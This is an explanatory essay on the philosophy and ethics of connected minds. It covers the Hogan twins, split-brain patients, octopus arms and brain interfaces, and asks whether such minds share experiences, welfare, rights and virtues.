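# Connected minds: whether they share welfare, rights and virtues

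## What are connected minds?

Connected minds are minds that pass thoughts, memories or sensations to each other directly, or that have some of the very same experiences. The usual candidates are conjoined twins with joined brains, the two hemispheres of a brain after surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerves between them, and artificial minds that engineers might one day link. Philosophers of mind have long argued over how many minds such cases contain. The ethical questions have had less attention, and they matter because most moral thinking assumes that each person's mind is separate from everyone else's.

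In an imaginary case, Anna and Ben are friends with separate homes, jobs and opinions. A surgeon has connected the part of Anna's brain that registers feeling in her left hand to Ben's brain as well as to the rest of her own. When a hammer falls on the hand, both of them feel the blow. Has one bad thing happened, or two? If Anna likes carpentry and Ben would rather she gave it up, does he have a right to a say in what she does with her own hand? If Anna takes the pain calmly and Ben flies into a rage, nobody would attribute the rage to Anna's character, because the link between them is slight. If the link also ran through their memories, plans and tempers, it would be harder to say whose patience or whose anger this was.

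The philosopher Jeff Sebo set out these questions about welfare, rights and character together in a 2022 talk, *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*. The talk draws on his joint work with Luke Roelofs, a philosopher who studies the metaphysics of connected minds.

### The basic terms

A subject is a being that has experiences or other mental states, such as pains, beliefs, memories, desires and intentions. If two people each have a toothache, their states are of the same type, but there are two toothaches, and curing one does not cure the other. Each toothache is a token, meaning one particular state in a particular mind at a particular time. Much of what follows depends on whether two subjects who feel "the same pain" have two tokens of one type or share a single token.

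Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in. *Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism* (Buscicchi and van der Deijl, 2023) discusses hedonic phenomenalism, the view that pleasant experiences have some felt quality in common. Critics object that such experiences vary widely (a hot bath feels nothing like a good joke). Attitudinalists hold instead that a pleasant state always involves an attitude, such as liking. If unpleasantness lies in each person's attitude to the throbbing, Anna and Ben could share the throbbing while each having their own unpleasantness.

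Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* defines a welfare subject, roughly, as a being whose life can go better or worse for it. A right is a claim that others must respect, such as the claim not to be assaulted, and a duty is something an agent must do or not do. Rights and duties are a separate topic from welfare because, as Mogensen points out, not everything people owe each other seems to aim at making anyone better off. Anna might owe it to Ben to ask him before she takes up boxing, even if asking does nothing for his happiness.

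Sebo treats virtues and vices, which are good and bad traits of character, as dispositions to behave in certain ways. An honest person, for example, can generally be relied on to tell the truth. A unit of moral analysis is whatever has welfare, rights, duties and character. In everyday life people treat the individual person as that unit, though a part of a person or a group of people might also qualify.

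### Networked and combined minds

Sebo divides connected minds into networked minds and combined minds.

Networked minds pass mental states to each other by the sort of route that normally runs inside one person. Someone who sees a fox in the morning can recall it at night through memory, without anyone describing it to them. Two people ordinarily have no such route, so one must do something, such as speak, point or frown, and the other must perceive it and work out what it means. Networked minds can do without these steps. In an interview recorded in autumn 2023 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Sebo offered two ways to picture this. One is telepathy, in which a thought or feeling goes straight from one person to another. The other is a deeper link, in which one person's experiences appear among another's memories as if the other had lived through them.

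Sebo's examples from nature are the Hogan twins, sisters who are joined at the head and have a bridge of neural tissue between their brains, and the octopus, which has a central brain and a smaller one in each arm. An octopus behaves partly as a single animal and partly as a set of arms acting on their own, which he compares to a federal government dealing with its states. He also includes AI systems, if any become conscious, because engineers could link them on a far greater scale.

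Combined minds share token mental states. They may overlap, or one may consist of others. Sebo's example of overlap is dissociation. After a trauma, a person may develop several alters, each with its own set of thoughts, feelings and dispositions that becomes prominent in particular settings. Two alters might be distinct enough to count as different personalities and still share some token beliefs or desires. His example of minds that consist of other minds is people acting together. Each of two friends intends to go for a walk if the other does, and because these intentions fit together, the pair intends to walk. The friends combine only as agents, and the example doesn't require the pair to feel anything. Sebo presents minds that share conscious experiences at several levels as a future possibility.

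Minds can be both networked and combined, because networking concerns how a state gets from one mind to another, while combination concerns whose state it is. An octopus, for example, might be a set of networked minds and also a combined mind, if the whole animal has a mind made up of the minds in its arms.

Three narrower terms distinguish these possibilities. In *neural telepathy*, minds are networked but share no states. The blow causes a pain in Anna and, through the surgeon's connection, a second, matching pain in Ben. In *mindmelding*, minds partially overlap, so that one pain belongs to both Anna and Ben while their minds otherwise remain distinct. A *hive mind* is a mind composed of other minds and shares some of their states.

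The philosopher William Hirstein borrowed the word "mindmelding" from the television series *Star Trek* and gave it a neurological meaning. In *Mindmelding*, Hirstein (2008) observes that conscious perceptions depend mainly on regions at the back of the cortex, while planning, decision-making and error correction depend mainly on the prefrontal lobes. He then imagines a surgeon who cuts the fibres between these areas in one person and runs them from that person's perceptual regions to someone else's prefrontal lobes. On his hypothesis, the second person would directly experience the first person's perceptions. This seems more like transfer than sharing, because the operation disconnects the first person's own prefrontal lobes. For both people to be aware of a perception at once, the original fibres would presumably have to stay in place too. Hirstein's shorter definition, on the Oxford University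 Press blog, does require the owners of two brains to share a single conscious state.

These terms are easy to confuse, especially in the case of the Hogan twins. Sebo lists the twins as networked, which commits him only to the claim that states pass between them. In *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, Cochrane (2020) argues that they most likely have some single token experiences in common, which would make them combined as well. But he concedes that almost anything the twins might say or do is compatible with two wholly separate streams of experience. They are therefore a serious but contested candidate for real sharing.

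How many connected minds there could be depends partly on what consciousness is, and Sebo compares the main views. On his account, the identity theory is the view that only certain kinds of brain can be conscious, which would leave few ways to combine minds into new conscious minds. If everything is conscious, as panpsychists believe, there are a great many ways. Functionalists think that anything with the right structure and function can have a mind, so their view allows a number in between. Sebo assumes a middle-ground view such as functionalism for the sake of argument. A reader who prefers the identity theory should expect fewer real cases than he does, and a panpsychist should expect more, but the ethical questions are the same for whatever cases there are.

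### The assumption that mental states have one owner

Mindmelding and hive minds both conflict with Exclusivity, the rarely stated assumption that every mental state belongs to exactly one subject. Exclusivity is closely related to the doctrine that conscious states are private, meaning that only one person can experience them directly. Privacy concerns access to a mental state rather than ownership of it, but someone who directly feels a pain seems to have as good a claim as anyone to being its owner.

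Hirstein finds the assumption that minds are private almost everywhere in the philosophy of mind, and calls it "little-examined". John Locke held in 1690 that nobody can know what appears in another person's mind, since one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to look. Thomas Nagel and John Searle disagree about whether the mind is physical but agree that it is private. Privacy is a premise in a short argument against materialism: no physical states are private, all conscious states are private, and so no conscious states are physical. The argument is valid, so a materialist has to reject one of the premises, and Hirstein rejects the claim that all conscious states are private. Wanting to defend materialism isn't evidence against privacy, however, and anyone content with dualism won't share that motive.

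Vincini writes in *Taking the mystery away from shared intentionality* that people in Western and non-Western cultures alike speak of some experiences as single events that belong to more than one person, and that modern Western thinkers by default dismiss such talk as illusion or metaphor. This is a fair reason to treat Exclusivity as an assumption that needs defending, but a weak reason to reject it, because the grammar of such talk is ambiguous. A couple who speak of "our grief" may well mean two griefs over one loss.

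### Do moral properties follow mental ones?

Sebo links this metaphysics to ethics by suggesting, "without fully establishing" it, that moral properties and relations correspond to mental properties and relations. On this view, if minds can connect, so can the beings that have welfare, rights and virtues. If parts of a person, the whole person and a group can all have minds at once, they can all be moral subjects at once. He described the project as only a few weeks old, and the suggestion is best taken as a working hypothesis.

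Whether connected minds are one or several is easier to judge for one moral property at a time, because different moral properties seem to depend on different features of a mind. Welfare depends at least partly on states with valence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sebo traces rights to sentience and interests, and duties to rationality, meaning the ability to act in ways that affect others and to assess those actions. Virtues are dispositions. Two minds can be connected without sharing all of these features. Anna and Ben share a sensation but no plans, so if the suggestion is right, their welfare may overlap while their duties and characters remain entirely separate. The two walkers have a joint intention but no joint feeling. The same pair of minds may therefore count as one for some moral properties and as several for others.

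The correspondence between moral and mental properties is also looser than it first sounds. Sebo follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in separating metaphysical questions from normative ones: even a correct theory of what makes somebody one self over time leaves open whether that self is the right unit for ethics. Sebo (2014) had already relied on a similar distinction in *The Just Soul*, where he argued that a person's day self and night self can be two units of moral concern even if they are continuous in body, psychology and life story, which many philosophers think is enough to make them one. His reason was that the two selves can stand in the circumstances of justice with each other, roughly the conditions in which parties with different aims need fair terms for living together. So when he says that moral properties follow mental ones, those mental properties must include disagreement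 about how to live, as well as memory and continuity.

Another possible objection to the suggestion is that some duties come from a promise, an office or a role, and two minds that were exactly alike could have made different promises. Sebo could reply that the capacity for duties depends on mental properties, while their content depends on history and circumstance. This weaker claim is plausible, and it is enough to start the inquiry.

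### Which links raise a counting problem?

People can mean quite different things when they say that two lives are bound up with each other. In a version of the hammer example without the surgical connection, Ben loves Anna and is upset to see her hurt. Her injury is bad for him, but only because he cares how she fares. Anna's pain and Ben's distress are two states of different types. Their interests are connected as those of parents and children are.

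Suppose a device detects Anna's pain and produces a matching pain in Ben, who need not care about Anna and may never have met her. Their states are now causally linked, and the moral stakes of what Anna does with her hand are much higher, since whatever hurts her also hurts him. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sebo gives the example of a roommate who hates horror films and inherits all of one's experiences. One could normally watch the film with headphones on or wait until the roommate is out, but if the roommate will inherit the memories, one has to ask whether to watch it at all. Working out the total harm in such a case requires no new principle, because there are two pains, or two sets of frightening memories, and each has one owner.

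A new difficulty appears only when a single token state belongs to both people. As long as Exclusivity holds, each pain has one owner, so adding up all the pains gives the same total as adding up what each subject feels. Suppose the pain in the hand has an unpleasantness of 10. With the device, there are two such pains, and both methods give 20. If the two people share one pain, a sum over states gives 10 and a sum over subjects gives 20. Philosophers divide into state-counters, who use the first sum, and subject-counters, who use the second.

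Sebo makes the same distinction. If two minds share a token welfare state, he says, both benefit or suffer from it directly. If they are connected through other mental states, their welfares remain separate, though the same event may well help or harm both of them, especially if they care about each other. The distinction can be hard to apply because one pair of minds can have all of these relations at once. Ben might share the throbbing with Anna, feel a separate flash of fear because of it, and also be sorry for her. Only the throbbing would raise the question of whether to count it once or twice.

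### How connections vary

Anna and Ben's link is small, fixed and confined to one hand. Other links could differ from it in many ways, and two overlapping groups of authors have tried to list them. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) discusses couples who use brain-to-brain interfaces, devices that carry information from one brain to another. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) discusses larger networks as well.

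Connected minds differ most obviously in how much the link between them carries. Zohny and Savulescu illustrate the range with three imaginary couples. "Connected companions" have only phones. A "harmonized pair" can transfer some thoughts and occasionally share an emotion, but each partner keeps a distinct identity. A "singular duo" has merged so fully that it speaks with one mind. The rate at which information flows and the proportion of each mind that the link reaches can vary independently. The proportion can also differ between the two minds. If a very simple mind overlapped with a very rich one, the shared states might make up most of the simple mind but only a small part of the rich one.

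Links also differ in which mental faculties they join. Lyreskog and colleagues distinguish direct control over another brain's activity, the exchange of motor information, and the exchange of mental content, and they expect each to raise its own ethical problems. Mental content can be further divided into sensations, emotions, memories and intentions. Which faculties a link joins probably matters as much as how much information it carries. A link that carried a lot of information between two visual systems might leave both people's plans and loyalties unchanged, while one that carried only a little information, all of it about intentions, could change what each person was responsible for.

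Connections also differ in direction. States may flow one way, both ways, or among many minds, and a two-way link may still be lopsided. By Cochrane's account, one of the Hogan twins can report what reaches both of her sister's eyes, while the other can report what reaches only one of her sister's. Present technology is mostly one-way and carries very little information. In BrainNet, a 2019 experiment that Lyreskog and colleagues describe, two people watched a game like Tetris while electrodes on the scalp picked up their decisions about whether to rotate a falling block. A magnetic pulse to the visual part of the brain delivered each decision to a third player, who couldn't see the board. That player weighed the two signals and chose, and in a second round the senders could correct a mistake. The interface is direct in Lyreskog and colleagues' sense because it stimulates the receiver's brain.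 It falls well short of networking in Sebo's sense because the receiver gets a signal to interpret, not the sender's thought. Lyreskog and colleagues allow that today's tools may be better described as means of communication than as collective minds.

Minds can be linked without knowing it. Lyreskog and colleagues also describe an experiment in which three monkeys jointly steered a marker through brain interfaces, each controlling two of its three axes of movement. They earned treats together, but none knew the others existed. The twins, by contrast, know that there are two of them. Zohny and Savulescu therefore include mutual awareness on their list, along with voluntary control (whether either party can switch the link off) and interdependence (whether one partner needs the other's brain to recall something).

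Links between minds also vary in time. They may last a minute or a lifetime, and may be steady or intermittent. How quickly a link forms may matter as much as how long it lasts. Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of the direct ties of memory, intention, belief and character between earlier and later selves. Zohny and Savulescu suggest that a gradual merger could preserve it, while a sudden one could break so many ties that the earlier people would in a sense have ceased to exist. In one of their cases, a singular duo splits back into the two original people for a few hours every week. The merged mind wants to take an antidepressant, but at least one of the original people does not.

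## Do two minds ever share one and the same experience?

Anna and Ben share a single throbbing because the story is set up that way, but real cases come with no such guarantee. Philosophers have looked for shared experiences in twins with joined brains, in patients whose hemispheres surgeons have separated, and in octopuses. Brain-to-brain interfaces may one day add more candidates. In all of these cases, the evidence that information passes between two systems is stronger than the evidence that they share a single experience.

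### The Hogan twins

Tatiana and Krista Hogan were born in October 2006. The bridge between their brains runs from one twin's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus is a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from every sense except smell. It also does some early processing and has an important role in pain.

Sensations seem to cross this bridge. When someone covers Tatiana's eyes, she can still report what Krista is looking at. Each twin can tell when and where someone touches the other's body, and their mother says they find this easier than seeing through each other's eyes. No one has reported sounds crossing, but Cochrane notes that this may only be because hearing is harder to test informally.

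The twins also seem to control some of each other's limbs. According to a 2014 documentary, scans showed Tatiana's brain processing signals from both her arms, her right leg and Krista's right arm. Krista's brain processed signals from both her legs, her left arm and Tatiana's left leg. The film does not specify whether these signals were for sensation, movement or both. Each twin can move all the limbs that the scans linked to her brain, and the footage suggests that each can move all four of her own as well. If so, both of them control Krista's right arm and Tatiana's left leg.

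The best-known story about the twins concerns ketchup. In Cochrane's version, taken from the 2014 film, Tatiana enjoys it and Krista tries to stop her from eating it. In Susan Dominus's 2011 article in the *New York Times Magazine*, Krista likes ketchup, and Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue when she wasn't the one eating. Perhaps their tastes changed in between. Either version suggests that taste crosses the bridge, but it is worrying that the most famous observation of the twins has two incompatible versions.

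Two scenes in a 2017 documentary bear on whether the twins share pain. In one, Krista says that her sister has a headache, and moments later both girls howl at exactly the same time. Asked who gets the headaches, Tatiana answers "both of us" and gestures widely. In the other, the twins fall while sledging and Tatiana lands on her buttock. Krista says afterwards that she felt it but it didn't hurt her. Researchers commonly distinguish the sensory side of pain from its unpleasantness, so Krista may have received the sensation without the unpleasantness. But both girls cried, and Krista agreed that she was crying because her sister was hurt, which sounds more like sympathy than shared pain. Their mother says she has never seen one twin happy without the other. She supposes that one twin's emotion sets off the other's, which would mean that each twin has her own emotion.

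The twins also say that they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane proposes a simple test, in which they silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same moment. They might be able to signal a few options through small movements, but signalling any one of a thousand numbers that way would be very hard.

When Cochrane wrote in 2020, nobody had published a test of this kind or any thorough scientific study of the twins. His evidence comes from documentaries, newspaper articles and the family's own accounts, and he warns that film-makers choose scenes for their entertainment value. A controlled experiment would hide each stimulus from everybody who might give a cue, and would record failures as well as successes. These controls are especially important because the twins can feel each other's slightest movement. The reports are consistent enough to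 make it likely that information crosses the bridge, but they are a poor basis for judging how much crosses or how reliably.

### One state or two matching ones?

If all the reports are accurate, the twins might have one unified consciousness, two that partly overlap, or two that are wholly separate. Cochrane sets aside a single consciousness. The strongest evidence against it is that each twin believes she can do some things that the other cannot, so there are probably two separate feelings of being in control. The twins' different preferences and occasional fights don't rule out a single consciousness, since it might contain two personalities.

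The remaining options are sharing and what Cochrane calls divergence, in which each twin has only her own experiences. Divergence could happen in two ways. The signal from Krista's stubbed toe might branch before either twin feels anything, and each brain might then produce its own pain. Or Krista might feel the pain first and Tatiana might then get a copy of it, as in neural telepathy.

Ordinary observation can't show whether the twins share one experience or each have their own. However closely their reports match, a sufficiently good copy of one twin's experience in the other would produce the same match. The twins could also share a sensation and still report it differently, because they might attend to it differently, or one might like it while the other disliked it. Even if they spontaneously spoke as a single unit, one might be speaking while the other received a copy of the feeling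 of speaking.

Brain scans would help a little more. If the relevant activity in the two brains happened at clearly different times, divergence would be likely. Activity at the same time would fit both views. It would be more suggestive of a shared experience if both twins reported seeing movement while the visual area that detects movement was active in only one of them. But a sceptic could say that this area produces a conscious experience only when it interacts with the rest of a brain, and that it interacts with each twin's brain separately.

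Cochrane thinks that one test would, in principle, settle whether connected twins share a sensation. The test is to change the felt quality of one twin's sensation, leaving everything else alone, and see whether the other twin's sensation changes too. If one can change without the other, there are two sensations; otherwise there is one. Nobody can carry out this test today, because it requires much finer control over the brain than neuroscience offers and would be far too invasive.

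The test is also not decisive. If experimenters failed to change one sensation alone, their tools might only have been too crude. If they succeeded, there would be two sensations after the intervention, but the intervention itself might have split a state that the twins had shared until then. Ruling this out would require a theory of what makes something one experience. The test is still useful because it shows that sharing and divergence are different claims about the world, even if nobody can yet check which is true.

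### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerves between the brain's two hemispheres. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, describe the classic test of patients who have had this operation. An experimenter shows one thing on the left of the patient's visual field and another on the right. The patient can say what was on the right and draw what was on the left, but cannot do the reverse. The usual explanation is that each hemisphere receives information from the opposite side of the visual field, and the left hemisphere controls speech.

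The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that such a patient houses two subjects. Her argument, as Gottlieb and Fischer reconstruct it, goes like this:

1. People who have lost a whole hemisphere, or the use of it, are still conscious.
2. Take a split-brain patient and ignore the left hemisphere. What remains is just like a person who has lost the left hemisphere, so it has what it takes to be conscious. The same goes for what remains when one ignores the right hemisphere.
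3. Two experiences are *phenomenally unified* if there is something it is like to have them together, beyond what it is like to have each. They are *access-unified* if their contents are jointly available for reports, reasoning and the control of behaviour.
4. Experiences are phenomenally unified if and only if they are access-unified.
5. In these patients, the contents within each hemisphere are jointly available, but contents in different hemispheres are not. So there are two experiential perspectives.
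6. Each subject has exactly one perspective, so there are two subjects.

The reasoning from hemispherectomy is strong because it requires no theory of consciousness. It doesn't establish two subjects by itself, since two hemispheres that could each support a mind alone might support one mind together. The fourth step is much easier to doubt. Tim Bayne and David Chalmers have defended an interpretation on which a patient's experiences are all felt together, though the patient cannot report them together. Some experimental evidence, which is disputed, also suggests that people experience more than they can report. If they do, a failure to report two things together is weak evidence that nobody experiences them together.

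Two subjects in one head need not share any experience. Sharing requires a third interpretation, called partial unity. Suppose a split-brain patient sees a key with one hemisphere and a ring with the other while feeling anxious. On the partial unity view, the anxiety is experienced together with the sight of the key and also with the sight of the ring, but the two sights aren't experienced together. If there are two subjects, they share a single anxiety. The idea has some support, since connections below the cortex survive the operation and emotion seems to be common to both sides. But defenders of two separate streams can reply that each hemisphere has its own copy of the emotion. The same choice between one state and two arises for the Hogan twins. Schechter set out a preliminary case for partial unity in 2014, but Cochrane observes that she doesn't adopt the view in her 2018 book.

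### Octopuses and the ninefold multiplier

About 350 million of an octopus's 500 million neurons are in its arms. The central brain sends broad commands, and the arms control most of the details. When an octopus brings food to its mouth, for example, the arm forms a bend like an elbow in the right place, using a programme of movement stored in the arm. A severed arm still grasps and responds to touch. The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante argues from such evidence that each arm is a cognitive system in its own right, which would give an octopus nine such systems, including the central brain.

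If each of an octopus's nine possible minds had its own welfare, an animal that people normally count once might count nine times. This possibility mattered to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has studied how to divide resources between species. In *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds*, a summary written for the organisation, Gottlieb makes three assumptions. The first is that only conscious states that feel good or bad contribute to welfare. The second is that mental states can be unconscious and still produce sophisticated behaviour. The third is that an animal should be presumed to house one subject unless there is robust evidence that it houses more.

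Gottlieb gives a probability of 0.025 to the hypothesis that octopuses normally house up to nine welfare subjects, and 0.035 to the hypothesis that they do so in rare circumstances, such as when all their arms have been amputated. He would go up to 0.1 for the hypothesis that a split-brain patient houses more than one subject.

These numbers are low because three things would all have to be true, and the evidence for each is weak. Each arm must have a mind, that mind must be conscious, and some of its conscious states must be pleasant or unpleasant.

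How an octopus arm behaves after amputation is a dubious guide to whether it has its own mind while attached. Many systems could work alone if separated but don't while they are part of something larger. Gottlieb and Fischer point out that inferring separate minds from amputation would also imply that an ordinary human houses two subjects, because cutting the corpus callosum would produce two. There is also evidence that the brain and arms of an intact octopus work closely together. In one experiment, octopuses used what they saw to guide a single arm through a maze, although visual information is available only to the central brain.

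Gottlieb and Fischer also find no evidence that the arms are conscious. Schechter's comparison with people who have lost a hemisphere doesn't help here, because no creature known to be conscious closely resembles a lone arm. The main theories of consciousness don't help much either. An octopus may have a global workspace, a system that makes information available to many parts of a mind at once, but that wouldn't mean each arm has one. Whole octopuses can quickly reverse a rule they have just learned, which some researchers take as a sign of consciousness, but nobody has shown that an arm can do this by itself.

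A severed octopus arm moves away from a pinprick, but this doesn't show that the arm feels pain. The legs of people with complete spinal injuries also withdraw from harmful stimuli, though those people feel nothing in them. In a 2021 study, Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid. They groomed the site until she applied an anaesthetic, and they later preferred the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic to the one where they had received the injection. This is good evidence that octopuses feel pain, but no evidence that their arms do, because Crook found that the central brain processes the harmful signal. The octopus may feel pain in its arm without the arm itself feeling it.

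Gottlieb's default assumption seems reasonable, but his result depends heavily on it. Most of his case is an absence of evidence, and few people have looked for consciousness in individual arms. Someone who started with no preference between one subject and nine would probably give nine a higher probability than he does. Even his probability of 0.025 isn't negligible. If an octopus has a 0.025 chance of housing nine equal subjects and otherwise houses one, the expected number of subjects is 0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 9 = 1.2, or 20% more than one. That is close to the most his estimate could support, since the hypothesis is up to nine subjects, and Gottlieb notes that some of them might have a much narrower range of welfare than others.

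Even if an octopus had nine minds, that would not be evidence that they shared an experience, because each might have only its own experiences. The closest case to sharing in this literature comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He suggests that an octopus may be one subject while its brain controls its arms, and two when the brain leaves the arms to act on their own as a network. On Gottlieb's reading, a single pain could belong to both subjects when there are two. Godfrey-Smith himself thinks it unlikely that octopuses contain several subjects.

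### Brain-to-brain interfaces

Existing interfaces provide even less evidence of sharing. In BrainNet, the experiment with the falling blocks, a sender's experience of deciding to rotate a block is unlike the receiver's experience of a magnetic pulse. If the two experiences differ in type, they cannot be one and the same experience. Greater accuracy wouldn't change this, because people can communicate accurately through any code they both know. An interface would be a candidate for sharing only if it made one stretch of brain activity part of how both people perceive or feel something. It would then raise the same problem as the Hogan twins, though with the advantage that an experimenter could turn the link off.

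### Where in the brain does a pain happen?

Cochrane tries to get around the lack of a decisive test by arguing from where conscious content occurs. Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where everything a person is conscious of comes together. Damaging a particular site can remove one aspect of experience, such as colour, and stimulating a site can produce one. Cochrane concludes that each aspect of an experience occurs where the brain processes it. On this view, the brain doesn't have to copy content to a special area to make it conscious. Copying would be wasteful, and evolution tends to reuse what already exists.

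He then applies this to pain, because important processing of pain happens in and before the thalamus, whereas most visual processing happens later. When Krista stubs her toe, her nervous system processes the signal up to her thalamus before anything crosses the bridge. Tatiana can receive the signal only by drawing on that processing. If some of the conscious content of the pain occurs there, both twins have that very content. Later processing, which locates the pain exactly and determines how to respond, may still be separate. In that case, the twins would share part of the pain, and each would also have a part of her own.

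The obvious objection is that what happens in the thalamus may not be conscious. Bayne thinks the parts of an experience become conscious only as a group. Another philosopher, Jesse Prinz, thinks a perception becomes conscious only when the brain has organised it to a fairly high level and made it available to working memory. If processes like these happen separately in each twin, the twins share only unconscious raw material.

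Cochrane replies by distinguishing the place where content occurs from the process that makes it conscious. The process could extend across a whole brain and still make the content conscious where it already is. As far as anyone knows, distant brain areas influence each other through synchronised rhythms or simple mutual stimulation, and he doubts that such signals are rich enough to carry a second copy of a pain. He admits that his reply is incompatible with some theories. If being conscious simply is being integrated into one global workspace, the twins cannot share an experience, because they don't have the same workspace.

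The reply works only if an experience is the same thing as its content. Cochrane allows that the twins might share a content while each has her own awareness of it, but he regards the content as the essential part because it gives the experience its felt character. Someone could reasonably hold that a pain doesn't feel like anything until somebody is aware of it, in which case there would be two painful experiences with the same content. Cochrane concludes that the twins share experiences, provided scientists confirm what the twins can do. He is still somewhat too confident, because his argument also depends on an unsettled view of what consciousness requires, but it does show that sharing is a serious possibility.

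### Can an experience belong to two subjects?

Some philosophers would say that an experience by its nature has one owner, so no fact about the brain could make sharing possible. William James called the gaps between different people's thoughts "the most absolute breaches in nature". Roelofs (2015), in *Combining Minds*, argues that the usual defences of Exclusivity fall short of showing that sharing is impossible.

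Two subjects are *distinct* if they are not identical, and *discrete* if they have no part in common. A person and that person's brain, if both are subjects, are distinct but not discrete. Roelofs rejects Strong Exclusivity, the claim that no experience can belong to two distinct subjects, but accepts Weak Exclusivity, the claim that no experience can belong to two discrete subjects.

One defence of Exclusivity is that an experience depends on its subject as a wave depends on the sea, and a wave cannot leave the sea and belong to something else. Roelofs replies that the wave also depends on the stretch of water it is passing through. An experience could likewise depend on both a whole subject and a part of it, so this defence at most rules out sharing between discrete subjects.

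Another defence appeals to privacy. If only the owner of an experience can know it directly, an experience with two owners seems to be public. Roelofs answers that it is still nothing like a public object such as a table, which anyone can in principle inspect. Only subjects who overlap where the experience occurs could know it directly, and everyone else would have to rely on what those subjects said and did.

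Weak Exclusivity is compatible with the Hogan twins sharing experiences. Roelofs suggests that if a region of brain belonged fully to both of two conjoined twins, they would be overlapping subjects even if they formed no larger subject together. How much Weak Exclusivity rules out depends on what subjects are. If a subject is something over and above its experiences, such as a body or a brain, then people with no body part in common cannot share a pain. But if a subject is made up of its experiences, any two subjects who shared a pain would have a part in common just by sharing it, so Weak Exclusivity would rule out no possible case.

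A more difficult objection, which Roelofs takes mainly from the philosopher Pierfrancesco Basile, concerns how experiences affect each other. It has three premises: an experience is essentially the way it feels; how it feels depends partly on the other experiences that accompany it, as wine tastes better in pleasant surroundings; and if two subjects share only some of their experiences, different experiences accompany the shared ones in each subject. A shared experience would therefore feel two different ways at once, which is impossible if it is essentially the way it feels. For example, if one twin enjoyed ketchup while her sister was disgusted by it, the taste they shared would have to feel different in each of them.

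Cochrane and Roelofs answer this objection differently. Cochrane thinks context changes the whole more than it changes the parts. Suppose both twins hear the note D, one with F sharp and the other with F natural. The first hears a major third and the second a minor third, but each can pick out the same D. Cochrane admits that if context did change the D itself, the twins could share it only if they also shared the context.

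Roelofs is willing to grant that context affects an experience's whole character, but finds the word "company" ambiguous. An experience's company could be the other experiences that a given subject has along with it, or all the experiences it is unified with, no matter whose they are. Suppose Anna smells sawdust and Ben tastes coffee while they share the throbbing. In the wider sense of "company", the smell and the taste both affect how the throbbing feels, in the same way for both people. The throbbing then has a single character, so there is no contradiction. But something about Ben's experience now depends on a smell that he cannot smell, which is odd, and Roelofs accepts that this needs explaining. Cochrane's answer is more convincing for simple sensations, such as a musical note, than for the ketchup, because pleasure and disgust may change the whole character of a taste.

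### The exclusion postulate

Integrated Information Theory, a theory of consciousness associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, rules out shared experiences. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), roughly measures how far a system's present state constrains its own past and future states, and how far that constraint depends on causal connections between the system's parts. According to the theory, a system is conscious if and only if it has more Φ than any system that overlaps it. This requirement comes from the *exclusion postulate*, under which only one of any overlapping sets of elements can be conscious.

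Under integrated information theory, the Hogan twins would have one consciousness if their two brains taken together had the most Φ. If Φ peaked separately in each brain, they would have two, and the bridge between the brains could belong to one conscious system or to neither, but not to both.

Almost anything with interacting parts has a little Φ, so without the exclusion postulate there would be consciousness in each neuron, in many groups of neurons, in whole societies and perhaps in the galaxy. Other theories face a version of the same problem. If a global workspace is enough for consciousness, the same workspace minus any one neuron is probably enough too, so a single head would contain a vast number of overlapping conscious systems. One can accept them all, in which case sharing is everywhere, or adopt a rule like the exclusion postulate.

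The postulate needs a defence of its own, because wanting to avoid a result isn't a reason to think it false. Tononi and his colleagues derive it from introspection, arguing that every experience has definite borders, with some things inside and others outside. They add that it is simpler to posit one conscious system than many overlapping ones. In *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch (2025) agrees with their conclusion but thinks that these arguments fail. Mørch explains that a system with a definite border can contain a part that also has one. A country with clear frontiers can have provinces with clear frontiers. Recognising the parts of something a theory already includes also doesn't make the theory less simple.

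Another problem for the postulate is that consciousness seems to be intrinsic, meaning that whether a system is conscious depends only on what that system is like, whereas having the most Φ also depends on the Φ of other systems. A region of the brain could stay exactly the same yet stop being conscious because a larger system around it had become more integrated. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, argues that this problem is not unique to Integrated Information Theory. One response is to accept that consciousness isn't intrinsic. Another is to say that maximal Φ accompanies consciousness but isn't the same thing.

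### Mørch's argument against overlap

Mørch's own argument, which doesn't use Φ, builds on work by the philosopher Gregory Miller and starts from two views of what a subject is. On the *substantive* view, associated with Descartes, a subject is something beyond its experiences, like a container that holds them. On the *deflationary* view, associated with Hume, a subject is just a bundle of experiences unified with each other.

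The substantive view allows two subjects to share an experience, since two containers can hold the same experience without contradiction. Mørch objects that nobody has ever observed a subject apart from its experiences, so it is simpler not to posit such subjects, and simpler still not to assign two of them to one experience. Good evidence of a shared experience would outweigh this argument from simplicity. Mørch thinks there is none, which is reasonable given how uncertain the twins' case is.

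She argues that overlap is impossible on the deflationary view. A bundle counts as a complete subject only if its experiences are unified with each other and not with any other experiences. Without the second condition, half of somebody's visual field would be a subject. Suppose Anna is the bundle of the sawdust smell and the throbbing, and Ben is the bundle of the throbbing and the coffee taste. Ben can exist only if the throbbing is unified with the coffee taste, and Anna can exist only if it isn't, so they cannot both exist.

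One could try to avoid this problem by positing two kinds of unity, one for Anna and one for Ben. Mørch replies that people are acquainted with only one kind and cannot form a positive idea of another. Miller suggests instead that unity is relative to a subject, so that the throbbing is unified with the coffee for Ben but not for Anna. Mørch thinks this brings back the substantive view, because it treats subjects as distinct from their bundles.

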